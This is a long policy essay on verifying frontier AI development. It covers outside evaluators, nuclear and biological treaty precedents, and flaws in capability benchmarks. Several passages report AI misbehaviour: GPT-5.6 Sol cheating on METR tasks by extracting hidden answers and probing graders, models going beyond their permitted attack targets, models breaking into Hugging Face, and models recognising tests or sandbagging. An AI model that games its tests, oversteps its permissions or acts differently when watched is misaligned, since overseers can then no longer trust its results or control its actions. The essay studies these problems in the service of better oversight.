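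There are also very few evaluators. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each to the summer exercise, and Apollo's team of six is large by comparison. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An estimated 10% of the original activity was missing from the transcripts, so even investigators inside the company had an incomplete record. Permanent teams at several developers would need many more qualified people, and evaluators might have to move them from research and pre-release testing.

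### Secrecy, cost and legal exposure

Companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. Evaluators working in a company's office may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their assignment. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can still be safer than remote access, because an attacker who breaks into an evaluator's network could use the evaluator's credentials to reach the developer's systems. The company can supply the laptops, record what evaluators open, seat them away from unrelated work and check what leaves the building. At OpenAI last summer, the evaluators had escorts and used devices that never left the premises.

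Evaluators would still remember what they saw, so contracts could stop them from joining a competitor for a time. A US rule similarly bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee who can move straight to a rival. But a company that controls an evaluator's notes, movements and contacts to protect its secrets can also use that control to steer the investigation.

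Assessments take time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. The AI-assisted analysis for the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce the burden, and developers could reuse some of the evidence in reports they must already file, such as California's summaries of internal risk. Missing a serious weakness can cost more. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody can show that an earlier assessment would have prevented it, but evaluators inside a company can check which tests its monitors cover.

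Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer. Evaluators may find something embarrassing or unlawful, and a court may order them or the company to hand over what they wrote. In 2020 a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The concern is immediate for OpenAI. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its models. A contract can require evaluators to warn the company of a legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. It can also bar the company from suing evaluators for testing within the agreed limits.

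Charnock and colleagues mention that a company could have the right to withdraw before publication. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would also let the developer suppress the worst findings. They accept that companies will largely have to bear the risk of exposure, since the assessments are meant to find problems. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them run that risk. A law requiring every frontier developer to host evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing.

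## Why rival states would need more than each other's reports

A national law can require every developer in the country to admit evaluators, but it does not apply abroad. Neither the US nor China can send inspectors into the other's laboratories without the other's consent. Without that consent, each government has only its own intelligence and whatever the other chooses to report.

Suppose two states agree to hold back from some dangerous kind of AI development and to exchange yearly reports. A state that keeps the agreement will report no violations, and so will a state that secretly breaks it, because cheating gives it an advantage only while the other side holds back. A government that thought there was a 20% chance its rival was cheating should therefore still think so after reading a clean report.

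An independent check can change that estimate. If *p* is the initial probability of cheating and *d* is the chance the check catches a cheat, a clean result lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If the initial probability is 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 11% when the check catches half of all cheats, and to about 2% when it catches nine in ten.

On this view, a declaration is useful mainly because it gives the checker something to test. If a government has declared 100 grams of plutonium, a laboratory measurement can prove that figure wrong. Nuclear inspectors came to rely on this kind of comparison after two failures in the early 1990s.

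### Iraq and the limits of checking what a state declares

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that states had declared. Inspectors counted and measured it, then compared the results with the operators' accounts. In Iraq they regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and their results largely matched the accounts. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

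Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Even then, Iraq at first denied enriching uranium, but admitted it that July after inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that show what kind of work took place there. The protocol is in force in more than 140 states.

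The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect the difference between correctness and completeness. For a state without the protocol, the Agency normally concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It can extend that conclusion to all of a state's nuclear material only if the protocol is in force and the Agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### North Korea's plutonium

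North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. Officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single operation in spring 1990. They said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA's laboratory work contradicted this account (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the sealed boxes where staff had handled the purified metal. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples.

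The first test measured how long ago the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. If *r* is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, roughly 20.6 × ln(1 + *r*) years have passed. A ratio of 5% means about one year, 10% about two and 16% about three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in spring 1990, every sample taken in mid-1992 should have been about two years old. The analyses instead suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

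The second test compared the plutonium with the waste. If both came from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241. The share of plutonium-240 was different, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The Agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea claimed, and would therefore have produced more plutonium.

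North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for variation in the fuel. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the boxes.

The samples proved the declaration wrong but could not show by how much. There might be a few tens of grams at most if the extra plutonium came from an older research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Finding out would require more samples from the waste.

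Member states then gave the Agency information about two suspected waste sites. US satellite photographs taken over several years appeared to show that North Korea had covered one site with earth and landscaping and hidden the lower floor of the other, a two-storey building. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992 and seen only one storey. North Korea refused to let them return, saying the sites were military and the Agency was using information from a third party.

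On 25 February 1993, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded that North Korea give the Agency access. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal. In its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not confirm the "correctness and completeness" of North Korea's declaration or rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

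The Agency hoped to learn more from the reactor's fuel, because rods from known positions in the core would have shown how long they had been there. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor and refused to let inspectors select the rods they needed, and by 2 June it was too late to select them. Albright's estimate that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms depended partly on intelligence, and the inspectors could not confirm or rule it out.

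### A treaty with reports but no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members and no system for verifying that they comply. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The reports now cover high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease, defensive research and past weapons programmes. A small support unit collects the reports but has no mandate to check their contents.

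For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members reported each year, and only a little over half have done so recently. A missing report is poor evidence of cheating, because many of the governments that don't file are small and have little to declare, and a completed report is not much better as evidence of compliance.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union filed the yearly reports when they began in 1987, while the programme continued. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of the institutes and left in 1989. President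 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Both problems are hard to solve in biology because equipment for growing vaccine strains can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours. Much AI research also has dual uses and leaves little physical evidence.

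### Governments that review each other

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, shows that governments can review one another seriously when a bad result costs them money. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries study a government's laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate both the laws and how well they work. The members then debate and adopt the report. The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" for increased monitoring or, in the worst cases, on its blacklist.

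The FATF cannot impose fines, but banks treat listed countries as risky. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments have responded by changing their laws. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but many were still much weaker at using them against criminals.

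The pressure is also uneven. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law requiring this disclosure in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

China and the United States are both members, so they already accept some peer review of this kind. But the reviews mainly examine laws, institutions and enforcement, which a government has to show to others to get a good rating. A two-week visit is unlikely to uncover a programme that the government itself wants to hide. A similar system for AI could test whether a country really supervises its developers. It would also need some equivalent of the banks, because their reaction to a bad rating is what harms the country.

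### What computing leaves behind

Computing power is the best candidate for an AI equivalent of plutonium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it one of the most promising areas for verification because large-scale AI needs a lot of it and it is physical and measurable. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so production has to be counted in only a few places.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California and New York, would occupy roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. This assumes that each chip is rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. The finished model is much easier to hide, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on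 a one-terabyte drive.

| What a state might declare | Evidence that does not depend on its word | How a cheat might avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power lines, electricity use | Spread the chips over many small sites or rent capacity abroad |
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers' production and sales records | Smuggle chips or make them in an undeclared factory |
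| Big training runs | Power use and traffic between chips, if trusted devices record them; staff who took part | Disguise the run as other work |
| Small runs, including changes to an existing model | Very little, since they can fall within measurement error | Keep them small |
| Algorithms | Publications, leaks, staff | Keep the method secret |
| Copied model weights | A record of the transfer, if someone was monitoring it | Carry out a drive |
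| Intentions | Later behaviour | Change plans after filing the report |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's approach to the upper rows of this table. A state would declare how it used its large computing clusters. Inspectors would confirm that the declared work produced the declared models and test those models against the agreed rules. They would also check that the declared work accounted for all the activity in known data centres, and search for hidden ones.

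Inspectors might repeat parts of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. Power meters in the data centre would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the activity there. Nuclear inspectors made a similar comparison in North Korea, where the plutonium, the waste and the declared history should have matched.

In 1992 inspectors could measure plutonium to date work done three years earlier, before they had ever visited the plant. But nobody can measure an AI chip to learn what it computed, even last month. Evidence of past computation exists only if someone recorded it at the time, in a form that the state could not alter. Someone trying to cheat might also design data or code to pass the repeat test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem.

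They describe six possible sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three methods with relatively little preparation, but those depend on somebody talking or on spies finding the right place. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the hardware methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think such hardware could be built in about two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

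*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. It lists difficulties including better algorithms, training spread over several sites, and working out what chips are doing when their owner wants to mislead inspectors. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a training run that took 32,000 chips would need about 3,600 two years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and monitoring more sites.

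In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% measurement error could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months, and warn that most of their methods may miss anything smaller. Someone could run a stolen model, or remove its safeguards, with far fewer chips.

A state that cheats will also choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 10% in hidden ones, it will build a hidden one. By the formula above, a clean inspection would then lower the estimated probability of cheating only from 20% to about 18%.

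Even perfect accounting would mostly show that no large training run went undeclared. Inspectors would still have to test the declared models, and those tests would have the same limits as tests within one country.

States may also refuse checks even when they aren't cheating. An enemy could use the location and capacity of data centres to choose targets, and devices that read traffic between chips might expose a model's design. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests using neutral data centres, built and guarded jointly, for the most sensitive work. Both states would first have to agree on where to put them and whose chips to use.

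### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents. They have published no agreement to inspect anything.

The United States and China began high-level talks on AI risk near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US restrictions on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a "trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, alarm in both governments over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials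 to discuss an emergency channel again.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The announcement did not specify which incidents would trigger the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

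In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The victim would have its own evidence, such as server logs, to compare with the other government's account, but an accident confined to a Chinese or American laboratory might leave the other side with no evidence. Triolo also notes that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The European Commission has such a rule but still learned of some incidents from the press.

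Bessent announced a further understanding after the presidents met in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

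A promise that weapons systems will wait for human approval would be among the hardest to verify, because whether a system waits can depend on a software setting. An inspector who saw the right setting one day would have little evidence of what it was the next day, and even less of what it would be in a war.

Verification is also politically difficult. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. A full list of China's chips and data centres would help the United States verify an agreement, but it would also show where those restrictions were failing. China therefore has a reason to withhold the list even if it intends to comply. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most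 the relationship can currently support, according to VOA.

### What unverified reports can still do

Supporters of early reporting reply that states cannot build a verification system all at once. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says self-reporting could be one of the first steps while better hardware is developed. Engineers on both sides would have to agree on what counts as a training run, an incident or an advanced chip, and they would discover disagreements before a crisis, while officials would learn whom to call. McGuire, despite his low expectations, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

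Old records can also help inspectors when a state later decides to cooperate. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared its plants' detailed operating records with the uranium it declared and found no sign that any was missing. An AI developer could likewise keep training logs and power readings now, although inspectors would trust them more if an outsider had held a sealed copy from the start.

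The Soviet Union submitted reports under the biological weapons treaty for years, but they neither stopped its biological weapons programme nor exposed it. Anyone who took the reports as evidence of good faith would have been misled. An unverified AI report could do similar harm if it led a government to relax its intelligence work.

Early reports are more useful if they contain statements that later evidence could contradict. A rival's intelligence service would struggle to disprove a description of a company's approach to risk, such as the Hiroshima questionnaire collects. A list of data centres giving their locations, power capacity and chip counts would be much easier to check, at first with satellite images and sales records and later with meters. A false entry might go unnoticed for years, but the state would have to keep its later declarations consistent with it, as North Korea failed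 to do with its 100 grams of plutonium.

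## Do the reported tests measure what a model can do?

System cards, reviews by rivals, audits and treaty inspections all depend on model tests. If a test is unsound, an honest developer will publish a misleading result, and a careful reviewer may well confirm it.

As in the hypothetical trial with sixty novices, one success can prove that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can rule it out. The success counts only if the model didn't already have the answer and the marking was sound. A model that fails may have refused, run out of time or needed a tool that the testers left out. If it needed a tool, repeating the test without that tool won't show whether the model could succeed with it.

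Elicitation therefore matters most when a result is reassuring. Developers accept this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of an association of AI companies, lists proper elicitation as a condition for a valid test and advises testers to distinguish refusals from inability. But testers cannot prove that they tried hard enough, because someone may later find a better prompt or tool.

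### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games without instructions, and models score higher if they finish in fewer moves. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

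The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what information stays available to the model. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

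The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but memory accounts for nearly all of the gap between them. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on the same two features. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in a set-up that raises its scores, but it uses these settings in its own products, and ARC Prize ran the September tests itself.

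Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features designed for it. The second score is usually more relevant to safety decisions, since a criminal using the commercial product would also have its memory features. A developer that tested for hacking ability without those features could truthfully report a low score and still badly understate the danger.

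Readers can easily confuse scores from different harnesses. Many compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### Three answers for one time horizon

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, by giving it software tasks that people have already timed. The length is how long the work would take a person, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, and the model may finish much faster.

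When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
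|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and each rule has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model stole the answer may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task without stealing. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes mixes skill at finding loopholes with skill at programming, although a safety tester would want to know about both.

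The confidence intervals cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and attempts, but not the uncertainty about how to score them. The interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours, so it excludes the estimates from both of the other rules.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so an independent evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own results. Anthropic similarly turned to a survey of its staff after its tests became too easy.

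Time horizons also depend on the chosen success rate, tasks and testing software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. A manager deciding what to delegate would probably care more about the 80% figure. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed.

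#### What a comparable report would state

Under the STREAM standard, reports of chemical and biological tests should include details such as the model version, the tools the model had and the margin of error. These cases show why reports of other capability tests need similar detail, and what else they should include.

| A report should state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version, active safeguards and reasoning setting | Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting |
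| Harness, memory and tools | At the same setting, Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% |
| Limits on time, computing and attempts | A low score may reflect a small budget |
| Success rate behind a time horizon | Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours or 70 minutes |
| Rule for cheating, with results under the alternatives | Sol has a horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Version of the test | GPT-5 appeared to improve by 55% |
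| Confidence interval, and which uncertainties it omits | Readers may take 11.3 hours as more exact than it is |

Some testers already publish much of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the exact prompt for its mathematics test, lists the software the model may use, and states that the model must submit an answer after using 660,000 tokens. ARC Prize now plans to report both of its set-ups with clear labels. Reports of dangerous-capability tests could likewise give one score from a common set-up, for comparing companies, and another from the strongest set-up the developer could build.

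### A trial with real beginners

Written tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet without AI. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

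The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance.

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the AI group and the internet group, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. There were only nine successes in total, so the ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

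Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2.5, which would raise a novice's chance of success from 10% to 25%. Under the model, the probability of some benefit was about 86%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

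The trial gives better evidence of how often novices succeeded with AI than of how much AI helped them. Four successes out of 77 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 13%. So most novices using a leading mid-2025 model would have failed, even without safety filters that might have blocked their requests.

These figures apply to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 arrived near the end of the trial, which finished in August 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The models in the trial often produced incorrect DNA sequences, which made them less helpful for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. Improvement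 in that skill alone could change the result.

The participants weren't determined attackers either. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the trial also made the work easier by supplying a working laboratory and dividing the work into distinct tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

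### Faulty questions

Tests sometimes contain errors. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, is one of the most prominent measures of AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, after human checks, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

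Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Faulty questions can therefore be a bigger problem for safety thresholds than for rankings. If a company's framework calls for stronger protection once a model scores 50%, a test that marks correct answers wrong could delay that protection even if it ranks every model correctly.

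Programming tests have had similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop relying on that popular benchmark, which is built from real software projects. Some models had probably seen its problems in training. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, instead.

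OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's recommendation to use it. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be faulty, while experienced engineers, working in groups of five, put the number at 249. Some automatic tests rejected correct programs for not matching details that weren't in the instructions. Others were so lax that incomplete programs passed.

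The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on faulty tasks. Some of these may reflect real skill, and others lax tests or cheating. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

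These audits are encouraging in one respect, because Epoch AI and OpenAI both found the faults with the help of AI models and published them. But the faults lasted for months or years even though thousands of people use these benchmarks. A company's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons gets far less scrutiny.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make a test misleading even if its questions are sound. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also behave worse, if it treats actions in a simulation as though they don't matter. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers programmed to recognise an emissions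 test.

The newest broad measurement of how well models tell tests from real use is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research programme LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

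These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They do not show how often it does so unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, because a model that was sandbagging could hide its ability to recognise tests as easily as any other ability.

#### How to read a clean result

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

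Suppose Astra would misbehave as often as Sol in real use, but behaves whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised half the tests, it would still misbehave in about 24% of them. To score 0% over many attempts, it would have to recognise nearly all of them. That is hard to do, so Astra's 0% score is some evidence of real improvement. It would be easier if every test used the same kind of trap, because a model that recognises the trap once may recognise it every time.

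Some evidence also suggests that awareness of being tested often changes a model's behaviour little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to reason about how its work would be graded had only modest effects on its behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

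This evidence is weaker for thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was probably the right decision, but it leaves the public without an independent verdict on that model.

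### How far better testing can go

Defenders of testing reply that testers can reduce most of these errors. They can repeat tests, ask other teams to replicate them, state the uncertainty and use versions of the model without restrictions. These remedies address different problems. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, but Astra would probably score close to 62.7% every time on the same forgetful harness. A second team that builds its own version of the test is more likely to expose a mistake in the original.

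One example involves a narrower time horizon, for tasks that Astra completes without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 30 minutes, using only mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and found 15 to 40 minutes. The agreement makes both estimates more credible. But Astra solved so many of the tasks that the second estimate could plausibly be anywhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Better replication won't help much with this, because the test is too easy.

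| Remedy | A reader | A peer | An insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Only for a released model and public questions, and it can be expensive: one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 | Yes, with more skill and some private questions | Yes, including on unreleased models and versions saved during training |
| Replicate it independently | Can reanalyse published data | Can build a different test of the same ability | Can compare test results with records of real use |
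| Check the uncertainty | Can see whether the report gives an interval and explains its scoring rules | Can rescore the transcripts it collects | Can rescore the company's original transcripts |
| Test an unrestricted model | Only if the developer has published the weights | Only if the developer provides one | Yes, if the company's terms allow it |

Few system cards let readers reanalyze the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its code and raw data, so anyone with the skill can try a different success rate or exclude a doubtful task.

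Outside evaluators are limited more by time and access than by ability. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's private reasoning. But SecureBio had four business days to test Astra before its release, NPR reports, although under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. When testers have so little time, their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists.

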